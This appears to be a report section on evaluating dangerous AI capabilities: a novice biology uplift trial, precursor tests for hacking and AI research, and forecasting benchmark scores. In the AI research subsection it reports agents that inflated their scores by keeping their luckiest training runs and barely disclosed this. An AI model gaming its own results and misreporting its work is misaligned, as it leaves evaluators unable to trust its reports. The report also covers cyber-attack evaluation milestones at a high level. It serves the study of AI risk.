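*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the trial that METR helped to run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind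 and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. All participants received four hours of training in using AI before they were assigned to a group.

In 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless, and the tasks were separate exercises that did not yield a dangerous product. Participants received goals without instructions and had to work out what materials and equipment they needed. Scientists judged whether each sample met the standard without knowing which group it had come from.

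The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI managed this (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The table combines the percentages from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* with the ratios from the paper. A ratio above 1 favours the group with AI.

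| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

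Every interval includes 1 (no effect), so none of these differences is statistically significant. One difference, in growing cells, became significant when Hong and colleagues looked only at people who had attended nearly all the sessions. In that group, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, against 62.5% of those without.

Because so few participants finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, which they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, though the data are also compatible with a small loss. An effect as large as the one in Zhang and colleagues' study is unlikely given these data.

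Participants with AI got further before failing. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner on average. For DNA assembly, they first requested materials earlier than the other group but were no quicker to submit a correct request, because the models often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

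Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to find it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Participants who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong, and that video may teach manual techniques better than text.

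Averages can also obscure results for the people who matter most. In the group without AI, about 12% produced the virus and 18% assembled the DNA. If success at one task were unrelated to success at the other, about 2% of the group would have managed both, but 6.6% did. A few capable people account for much of the success, and somebody who set out to make a weapon might be more like them than like the typical volunteer. Only nine people across both groups managed both tasks, which is too few to measure how much AI helps people like them.

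A much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory had results more favourable to AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes and the internet group had two or three (the paper's description and its total disagree). Staff gave hints to anyone who was stuck, and people could mostly complete the task without AI, which left little room to detect uplift. Still, the result resembles the larger trial's result for growing cells, where successful participants with AI typically needed three attempts instead of four. In both trials, AI seems to have helped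 people avoid some failures on a task that many would eventually have completed anyway.

During preparations, the Los Alamos team also saw a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and audio repeatedly tell volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button.

### Experts with plans

Developers have also tested people who already know biology, though mainly on written work. Anthropic's 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview describes trials in which PhD-level biologists worked on virology protocols and on plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI earned an average of 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable. In 2025, Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.5 nearly doubled the scores of PhD-level biologists on a written virus reconstruction task.

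These trials cover the planning stage of the chain, and they show a clearer benefit for experts than the laboratory trials did for novices. They do not show whether the experts would have achieved more in the laboratory. METR calls for pilot studies of expert uplift now, but warns that they will be considerably harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure.

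### False alarm or early warning

Whether the virology scores raised a false alarm, under the definition used here, depends on a period that nobody fixed in advance. If someone took o3's score in April 2025 to mean that AI would give novices a large advantage in the laboratory that summer, Hong and colleagues' results are strong evidence against that belief. The results surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions about them, and METR reports that several people then lowered their estimates of current risk. But if someone took the score to mean that the advantage would appear within two years, nobody could call the warning false before April 2027.

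The argument that the test raises a false alarm is that written knowledge was never the main obstacle. On this view, novices fail because they contaminate their cells or misjudge what they see, and better answers to written questions will not change that. The popularity of YouTube and the weak relation between AI use and success support this view. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) adds some evidence from newer models. It gave AI agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked them to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but met only about 41% of the criteria. Results with one-sentence hints suggested that the models often had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it. Since the criteria follow what each laboratory decided, an agent that proposed a different but sensible experiment could lose marks. The scores still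 suggest that a gap between knowing and doing persisted into late 2026, at least for models working alone.

The first argument for an early warning is that the trial was too small for the success rates it observed. Its planners had assumed that about 19% of the group without AI and 40% of the group with it would finish the core tasks. Actual success rates were near 6%, which left only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the lack of a significant difference on that measure is weak evidence against an effect of that size. The pooled estimate is more informative because it uses all the tasks, but it is also consistent with a doubling.

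*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, SecureBio and RAND, November 2026) re-examined the trial's transcripts and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. In its comparison, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method for joining them, while a 2026 model gets both right. Such errors are failures of knowledge and planning, which better models can correct, so the date of the trial matters. The incorrect advice also fits the scores on the virology test, where the best models of the time were wrong more often than right.

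Correct advice achieves little if inexperienced people cannot carry it out. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience offers weak protection because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports this. They had expected growing cells to be hard without a mentor, yet more than half of the participants without AI managed it. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks, even though someone else had equipped the laboratory, so inexperience was still a serious obstacle for most people over eight weeks.

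People with some training need less help than beginners, so AI could enable them to do something dangerous before it enabled novices to do it. In that case, a trial that tested only novices would give a late warning about trained people. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed AI's effect on participants' ability to grow cells, but nobody in their trial had much experience. Uplift for novices would still be important because there are so many more of them.

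The virology test seems to have been premature as a warning about novices doing laboratory work and a poor guide to the size of the effect, though it may still have been right about the direction. The reanalysis makes it more plausible than it was when the trial appeared that the test gave an early warning. But the evidence for this is better advice, and nobody has yet shown that the advice produces better laboratory work.

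### What a repeat trial could settle

The most direct test would be to repeat the study with 2026 models, the same tasks and the same kind of participants. Active Site has said it intends to repeat the study, but no results from a laboratory trial with 2026 models appear to have been published by early December 2026. If scores on the virology test rise before real ability does, the AI group's advantage should grow along with the scores, particularly in DNA assembly, where bad advice greatly hindered participants in 2025. If models now give correct advice and novices still fail at about the same rate, the false-alarm reading would become much more plausible.

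The repeat would need enough participants to detect the effect in question. Suppose that 6.6% of people without AI again complete the core tasks. A standard calculation, with the same kind of one-sided test as before, suggests that about 75 people per group would probably be enough to detect a rise of 15 percentage points, METR's example of what a future trial might find. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 13%, the trial would need about 250 people per group, and for a relative rise of 42%, the pooled estimate from 2025, it would need about 1,200. Success at individual steps is more common and so easier to compare, but an advantage in early steps is weaker evidence that anyone could complete the whole process.

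Two extra groups would help explain the repeat's results. One could work from expert-checked written instructions. If they also failed, correct advice alone would not be enough, and a model could do better only by coaching people through what they saw and did. If they succeeded, the quality of advice would be the limiting factor, and the rising scores would be more worrying. The other group could be people with a year or two of laboratory training. METR says that most of a trial's costs are fixed and that adding another model for participants to use is straightforward, though extra participants would still need laboratory space and supervision.

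A finding of large uplift would raise estimates of the danger, but less than proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, respondents associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

Repeated trials would also help establish which proxy score corresponds to danger, which the worked example could not do. The 2025 trial provides roughly one data point. When the best models scored in the low 40s on the virology test, AI made novices perhaps 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task. One uncertain point is not enough to show how quickly the advantage grows with the score. METR proposes laboratory trials about twice a year to check the question sets, which developers would continue to run on every model in between. The plan assumes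 that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial shows after release that a model is dangerous. A company cannot do that once it has published the model's weights for anyone to download, so the proxy score may be its only evidence when it decides whether to publish them.

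## Precursor tasks in cybersecurity and AI research

A precursor task tests a component skill that a dangerous capability requires, so a model that lacks the skill must also lack the capability. Taking over a company's computer network, for example, seems to require finding and exploiting flaws in software. If it does, evaluators can rule out this capability in a model that cannot break into even one deliberately vulnerable program, without building a network for it to attack. A precursor task should therefore have a tighter link to danger than a proxy test, such as a set of virology questions. Good answers to those questions tend to go with skill in virology, but neither guarantees the other.

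Passing a precursor task, like passing any easy test, rules out only one obstacle. Models cannot gain a capability before they gain a skill it depends on, but they may gain the two on the same day or two years apart.

### From component skill to red line

Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) calls these components "but for" skills, because a certain action would be impossible without them. It arranges them in zones, from basic abilities up to those just short of a "red line", where the risk becomes unacceptable. Under this proposal, a developer would tell government AI safety institutes about each precursor as soon as it found one, before deploying the model. The institutes would guard the information more closely the nearer the skill was to the red line, and would alert one another. Companies could also tie safeguards to each zone instead of waiting for a model to reach one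 distant threshold.

Apollo Research illustrates the idea with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Hacking makes an easier example because tests for most of the steps already exist. Its zones might look like this:

| Zone | What the model can do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the red line | Explain known flaws and run simple commands | Questions in a chat window |
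| Closer | Exploit a flaw in a program built to be vulnerable | Capture the flag exercises |
| Close | Link many such steps until it controls an undefended network | Cyber range (a simulated network) |
| At the red line | Do the same to well-defended networks, repeatedly | Cyber range with active defenders |

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has worked through a similar list since 2023. It now plans to build cyber ranges with monitoring and defenders, because undefended ranges will soon be so easy that they no longer separate the best models.

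Companies use the same logic in what the Frontier Model Forum calls a bottleneck assessment. Experts identify a skill that they believe attackers lack and would need to cause severe harm, and evaluators test whether the model supplies it. If it does not, the developer can argue that the risk would be low even if everyone had the model.

### Partial credit

If a long attack is scored only as pass or fail, a model that fails at the last step gets the same zero as one that fails at the first. Evaluators can learn more by dividing the attack into milestones and counting how many the model reaches. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* does this with The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged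 22 and was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts.

Simple arithmetic shows why the count is useful. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at every step and an attempt ends at the first failure.

| Success rate per step | Average steps completed (of 32) | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
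| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |

An evaluator who recorded only completed attacks would see almost no successes until the model succeeded at 90% of steps. The attack success rate would then jump from 3% to 52% as the model's success rate on steps rose from 90% to 98%. The average number of steps completed rises throughout, so tracking it would give advance warning of the jump.

Real steps vary in difficulty. By this arithmetic, a model that averages 16 steps should finish about a fifth of its attempts, but Opus 4.6 finished none. Ten attempts are too few to prove much, but the result is consistent with a few difficult steps stopping most attempts. Getting stuck early in a chain can also hide a model's skill at later steps. Mythos Preview failed AISI's other range, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part, so AISI could not tell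 whether it was bad at attacking industrial systems. A model that got past that part might show every later skill at once.

Google DeepMind was working on graded scores two years earlier. *Dangerous Capability Evals* (Phuong, 2024) described the company's tests of hacking, persuasion, self-proliferation (whether a model could earn money and keep copies of itself running), machine learning work, and a model's reasoning about its own situation. DeepMind wanted its tests to trigger safeguards some time before a capability became dangerous. Phuong said that the existing tests were "definitely not at the threshold" where radical action would be justified, and that there was very little research on how to estimate when a model that failed a test would pass it.

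DeepMind measured how much help a model needed, in bits. In one version, a person chooses the best of several suggestions from the model at each difficult point. Choosing among eight gives the model at most three bits, since 2³ is 8, so a model that needs such help five times needs up to 15 bits. If the model never suggests anything useful, evaluators can write out a human solution and calculate the probability that the model would have produced it. A probability of one in 1,024 corresponds to ten bits. DeepMind hoped the number of bits would fall smoothly as models improved, so that evaluators could plot it and estimate when it would reach zero.

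A weakness of graded scores is that a rise may reflect the evaluators' effort as much as the models' ability. In Phuong's figures, scores on most of the tests rose by about 20% in the two or three months between two versions of Google's Gemini model. DeepMind's evaluators then spent a few weeks on better elicitation and gained roughly another 30%. AISI likewise found that Mythos Preview kept completing more steps as it got more computing power, up to the limit of the test.

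### Hacking tests and the first restricted models

Cybench, a public benchmark, consists of 40 capture-the-flag exercises from four hacking competitions. In each one, the model has to exploit a weakness to recover a hidden piece of text, so a computer can check the answer. The exercises test separate skills, such as attacking a website or breaking badly implemented encryption.

In its safety report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported single-attempt success rates on Cybench of 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 93% for Opus 4.6. It declared the benchmark saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to separate better models from worse ones. Two months later, Anthropic disclosed that it had been marking some correct answers as wrong. The corrected scores were 89% for Opus 4.5 and 100% for Opus 4.6.

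| Date | Tests | Developers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Before this month, no model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises | |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 scores 79% on Cybench (89% corrected) | OpenAI expects its models to reach its "High" level for hacking "in the near future" |
| 5 February 2026 | Opus 4.6 scores 93% (100% corrected) | OpenAI treats a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High for the first time |
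| 7 April 2026 | Mythos Preview scores 100% and completes a full range | Anthropic restricts the model to selected partners |

Because of Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, Anthropic restricted access to companies and open-source projects that would use the model to secure their own software. The restriction came two months after Opus 4.6 reached the ceiling on Cybench, and about four and a half months after Opus 4.5 came close. On a looser definition of restriction there was no gap, because OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with "trusted access for advanced capabilities" among its safeguards on the same day that Opus 4.6 came out (Fortune, 2026).

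Two months is less time than many safeguards take to build, so a developer that waited for Cybench scores to reach the ceiling would probably have been late. A developer that watched for the first successes on the same kind of exercise would have had far more notice, because about a year passed between models first completing AISI's expert-level exercises and the first complete attack on a simulated network. This is only one case, and attacking a network without defenders is still some way from the red line, but it suggests that an alarm is most useful when models first pass a hard precursor task.

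Cybench showed almost no difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but a harder test showed a large one. Anthropic gave each model crashes caused by flaws in an old version of Firefox and asked it to turn them into a working attack, with half marks for partial control. Opus 4.6 had managed such attacks only twice in several hundred earlier attempts, whereas Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably. The test left out most of the browser's usual outer defences, so success did not show that a model could attack a real user.

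One result on this test complicates the use of partial credit. When Anthropic removed the two most exploitable flaws, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored higher. After reading a few of its attempts, Anthropic suspected that Sonnet 4.6 could recognise those flaws but could not finish exploiting them, and that it explored the others more thoroughly once they were gone. If so, a model that gains one component skill may score worse until it gains the next.

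OpenAI chose its precursors by studying past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), all of them required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI tests each skill separately and considers good results on all three necessary but not sufficient for High capability, the level at which a model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. Every earlier model had fallen short on at least one test. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

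The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. On OpenAI's consistency test, the two models scored 87% and 90%. OpenAI ran 34 exercises three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be luck. Graded scores help evaluators see that a model is approaching a threshold, but noise can still affect whether it appears to cross it.

### Research engineering without research

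In AI research, the concern is that a model could do the work of AI researchers and so speed up the development of its successors. Engineering skills are the precursors that evaluators have tested most. METR's RE-Bench, for instance, sets seven machine learning engineering problems, such as making a program run faster, and compares AI agents with human experts who work under the same time limits. Most of the researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) predicted in August 2024 that a model able to solve the engineering tests of the time would significantly accelerate AI research.

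Models then passed many of those tests. The best agents overtook the human baseline on RE-Bench in 2025. Opus 4.6 exceeded most of the thresholds on Anthropic's own tasks for ruling out the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. It sped up the training of a small language model 34-fold, where a fourfold speedup would have represented four to eight hours of expert work. On a second set of tasks, modelled on Anthropic's own research projects, a score below 0.6 would have ruled the capability out. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612.

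Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 failed many real research tasks that a new employee would have found straightforward. Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing research staff either. Anthropic saw capabilities rise faster around the time of that model, but the cause it could identify was advances that people had made without meaningful help from AI.

Two studies published later in 2026 tested for the skills that the engineering tests had missed. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report an Epoch AI experiment in which agents had to invent a training method from scratch. Their results were compared with those of a recent method devised by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen this method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. GPT-5.6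 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after allowing for that. Most of this gain seems to have come from techniques the model already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest outcomes, and their transcripts show that they recognised the effect this would have. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention them. Partial credit becomes unreliable if evaluators take an agent's word for which milestones it has reached.

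Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a design they call a shadow evaluation. For each of two unpublished papers, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of model use and further computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' reports as if they were conference submissions.

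The agents did all the engineering without human help. The authors still clearly rejected both reports, giving them two and one out of six overall. Both agents had proposed promising directions, then dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours based on evidence from small or artificial datasets. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out problems that the human graders later raised, and the agents responded by adding caveats. They left more than half of their model-use budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

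These results suggest that research requires judgement about what is worth pursuing, and that the engineering tests did not measure this judgement. Owen and Bye's results suggest that execution is also a problem, since newer models did not match the human method even though their training data probably included it. Both findings can be true if agents can build a working experiment but often fail to get the last and hardest part of the gain from it.

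Both studies are small. One used a single invention and the other used two papers. In the second study, the graders knew that an AI had written the reports and might have preferred their own approach. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by two of the researchers, acknowledges that both are known for a particular position on self-improving AI, which could have influenced the work. Stronger models have come out since. Owen and Bye write that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

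### Whether precursors come first

Barnett and Thiergart argue that using precursors to forecast danger assumes, without justification, that measurable precursors exist and that evaluators can detect them before the dangerous capability emerges. They say the plan could fail if the time between the precursor and the dangerous capability is shorter than the interval between tests. It could also fail if no precursor appears first, for instance because a new training technique or a better way of prompting an existing model produces the precursor and the dangerous capability at once.

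A true prerequisite cannot arrive after the capability that needs it, so the disagreement is mainly about the length of the gap. The hacking record partly supports each side. Models mastered isolated exercises well before they completed a whole attack, as the theory predicts, but the final gains came quickly. On the Firefox test, models went from almost never succeeding to succeeding reliably in one generation. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that AISI's industrial range remained unsolved in April 2026 and that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts a month later.

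Apollo Research's zones partly address the risk that a precursor gives no useful warning, since a developer that watches many precursors does not depend on any one of them. If each of three precursors had a 30% chance of giving no useful warning, and the chances were independent, all three would fail only 2.7% of the time. But if one improvement raises every skill at once, like the third factor that Barnett and Thiergart describe, the chance that all three fail could be nearly as high as 30%.

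They accept that a sudden jump matters less for misuse, because thorough testing could still find the new ability before release, and the developer could then withhold the model. This reasoning does not apply to a model that might escape human control during training or internal use.

A supposed prerequisite may also prove unnecessary. An intruder with a stolen password can enter a network without exploiting any software flaw. A person working with a model can supply a skill it lacks. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model with partial competence might also learn a missing skill during a task, from material available to it. OpenAI's three skills are drawn from attacks by people, but an AI system that could attack thousands of targets cheaply might do great harm without being consistent.

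In AI research, agents could improve AI through narrow tasks with measurable results, without ever developing the judgement to choose good questions. AI as Normal Technology expects this to bring faster progress on things like efficiency, but no general explosion, because the slowest part of the work limits the whole. If agents did four fifths of the work a hundred times faster and the rest did not speed up, research would go about 4.8 times as fast. That might still be enough to worry a developer concerned about the pace of progress. Whether judgement is a prerequisite therefore depends on where the developer sets its threshold.

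The Frontier Model Forum's remedy is to simulate a large part of the threat and let the model, or people using it, reach the goal by any available route. Evaluators then don't have to assume that any particular skill is a bottleneck, but, as with any realistic test, they lose much of the lead time.

The AI research tests have the opposite problem, because models pass a precursor so early that it stops being informative. Opus 4.5 crossed Anthropic's 0.6 threshold in November 2025, yet a much stronger model was still not close to replacing researchers the following April. Anyone who used the threshold as a warning sign would have raised the alarm very early. Anthropic had intended it only for ruling the capability out, which it could no longer do once a model had crossed it.

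Evaluators can replace an expired precursor with a harder one. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it, which should make it easier to find the skills that models still lack. But those skills are harder to score automatically. In the shadow evaluations, each paper needed graders who had already worked on its question for months, and the researchers spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's review of public models in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise concluded that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic based its judgement about Mythos Preview mostly on its staff's experience of working with the model, and conceded that it was difficult to show outsiders this evidence.

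## Extrapolating from scaling trends

A rising score on a precursor task shows that models are getting closer to passing, but a developer that needs six months to build safeguards also has to estimate when a later model will pass. Researchers can already predict well how a language model's errors in predicting text will fall as developers use more computing power and data, because the errors follow a smooth curve known as a scaling law. That curve does not show which tasks the model will be able to do. To forecast those, researchers look for a consistent relationship between a model's general ability and its score on a particular test.

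### From release date to test score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of forecasting the scores of the best models. Four of the six take two steps. The forecaster first fits a straight line,

*A* = *u* + *vx*,

where *A* is a measure of general ability and *x* is either a model's release date or the logarithm of its training compute (the amount of computation that went into training it). The forecaster then converts ability into a test score *y*, between 0 and 1, with an S-shaped curve called a logistic curve:

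*y* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*p* + *qA*))).

The constants *u*, *v*, *p* and *q* come from the results of past models. The score rises fastest at one half and slowly near 0 and 1. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by the same factor. The other two methods skip the ability measure and use the S-shaped curve to relate the score directly to date or compute.

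Substituting the first formula into the second gives another logistic curve in *x*, so all six methods produce the same kind of curve. The two-step methods benefit from using more data. A direct fit uses only the models that held the record on the test, and there may be very few of them, while a two-step fit uses every model that has taken the test to estimate how ability translates into scores.

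Pimpale and colleagues tried two measures of ability. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The other, PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models. Earlier researchers had found that it accounts for about 80% of the variation in scores.

They then backtested the methods, which means checking their forecasts against past data that they were not fitted to. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next group's scores on six benchmarks. They repeated this after fitting the methods to the two oldest groups, and then to the three oldest. The table gives the typical error for the best models, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score.

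| Starting point | Through PC-1 | Through Elo | Direct fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 0.082 | 0.095 | 0.125 |
| Training compute | 0.105 | 0.197 | 0.119 |

Adding PC-1 to forecasts that started from release date cut their error by about a third, and adding Elo cut it by about a quarter. Adding Elo to forecasts that started from compute made them much worse.

Release date did well here, although it was the worst predictor of model scores in general, with an error of 0.146 against 0.102 for compute. Companies release weak models alongside strong ones, so a model's release date is a poor guide to its score, but the best score to date tends to rise steadily. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that date works because it combines growth in computing power with better algorithms, which makes it a rough stand-in for effective compute (training compute adjusted for algorithmic improvements).

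Some of the backtest's test periods were as short as two months, and few models set records in any of them. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they had little evidence about how well the methods work over longer periods. This limitation matters for lead time because building safeguards can take much longer than two months.

### Three forecasts for January 2026

A longer test came from their forecasts for three sets of agent tasks: Cybench, RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real programming problems. They used release date to predict Elo, and then Elo to predict test score, because companies no longer publish the training compute of most leading models.

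For two of the tests, the paper made separate forecasts for low and high levels of elicitation. The low forecast used results from the researchers' own simple agent software, which was the same for all 17 models they tested. The high forecast also used the best published results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench problems with the simple software and 62.2% with the best public software.

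Epoch AI recorded the best scores at the end of 2025 when it analysed a forecasting survey.

| Test | Low forecast | High forecast | Best score, end of 2025 | Error in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% | At most 3 months too early |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% | At least 6 months too late |
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts) | 0.73 | None | 1.13 | At least 16 months too late |

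The last column is a rough conversion. Pimpale and colleagues also estimated when models would reach a higher score on each test, such as 90% on Cybench in December 2026. The logistic curve between the two forecasts gives the date when they would have expected the score that models had already reached, which for Cybench was about July 2026. A developer that needed six months for safeguards and relied on that date would have started work on them at about the time models reached the score.

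The stated uncertainty for Cybench was also too narrow. The 95% interval for reaching 90% ran from April 2026 to April 2029, but Claude Opus 4.6 passed that mark in February 2026. Pimpale and colleagues calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling their data, which measures how much the forecast depends on the particular models in the sample but does not allow for a change in how developers train models. They had warned of such a change, because they fitted nearly all their curves to models that predate the first reasoning models and thought progress might be faster afterwards.

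Differences in elicitation explain part of each miss. The RE-Bench forecast used scores from METR, which had not put much effort into elicitation, so Pimpale and colleagues thought 0.73 might be too low. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven problems. Few people had yet tried hard to elicit the best performance on Cybench, which is why the high forecast was only 11 points above the low one. A curve fitted to those results could not include gains that evaluators had not yet looked for.

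The SWE-bench forecast was too high, possibly because its curve assumed that models could eventually reach 100%. Epoch AI cites analyses that found errors in perhaps 5% to 10% of the problems, though it doubts that these errors kept scores near 80%. In its own runs, 87% of the problems were solved by at least one model.

### How a few points move the date

A forecast from early scores is very sensitive to small errors in them. Suppose the best model scores 10% on a test, and six months later a new model scores 20%. On a logistic curve, the logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount each month. Writing *L*(*y*) for ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)), the wait from the second reading to a target score *T* is

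6 × (*L*(*T*) − *L*(second score)) / (*L*(second score) − *L*(first score)) months.

For a target of 80%, the estimate is about 20 months. If better elicitation would have raised the second reading to 25%, the estimate falls to about 14 months.

| Second reading | Months until 50% | Months until 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 22.5 | 40.5 |
| 20% | 10.3 | 20.5 |
| 25% | 6.0 | 13.6 |

On a test with 40 exercises, such as Cybench, the three readings differ by two exercises each, which could easily be due to chance. Scoring five points higher brings the forecast date forward by seven months, while scoring five points lower pushes it back by 20. The forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues also had a longer tail on the late side. A developer for whom preparing too late is worse than preparing too early should plan around the early end of the range, even though most of the uncertainty is at the late end.

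Errors matter most when scores are low. The best method in the backtest has a typical error of eight points. On the curve that passes through 10% and 20%, climbing eight points takes about two and a half months from 50%, but more than a year from 2%. The earliest readings therefore offer the most lead time but the least reliable dates. More readings and more exercises in the test would help, but neither would correct a wrong assumption about the shape of the curve. If flawed questions limit the top score to 90%, the time needed to reach 80% in the original example grows from 20 months to 24.

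### Sudden jumps

Some scores stay at zero for several generations of models and then rise steeply, so there is no trend to extrapolate until it is almost too late. In 2022, researchers noticed such jumps on certain tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and Wei and colleagues called them "emergent abilities". In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps depended heavily on the scoring method, and showed that a sudden leap on one measure could be a smooth rise on another.

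The logistic curve shows how both descriptions can fit the same progress. Suppose each new generation of models multiplies the odds of completing a task by ten.

| Generation | Odds of success | Chance of success | Expected passes in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 2 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 3 | 1 to 100 | 1% | 0 or 1 |
| 4 | 1 to 10 | 9% | 5 |
| 5 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 25 |
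| 6 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 45 |

An evaluator who counts passes sees almost none for three model generations, and then sees the pass rate rise from 1% to 91% over the next three. If the evaluator could measure the chance of success directly, they would see steady progress from the start and could predict the fifth generation's result from the first two.

Evaluators have several ways to measure progress before a model's success rate jumps. For example, they can give partial credit for completed steps, or calculate how likely the model is to produce a known correct solution. Google DeepMind used the second method when it measured in bits how much help a model needed. This method can distinguish a chance of one in 10,000 from one in 1,000 without tens of thousands of attempts. However, a task may have many correct solutions, so the probability of any one of them can be far below the model's overall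 chance of success.

Evaluators can also fine-tune a weaker model, training it further on worked examples of the task. If it succeeds after a few examples, it probably had most of the necessary skill already, and a somewhat stronger model might succeed without them. If thousands of examples make no difference, the ability is probably further away. The result can be a false alarm if fine-tuning taught the model something that later models will not learn on their own. When the task is dangerous, evaluators also have to write dangerous examples, and they end up with a more dangerous model.

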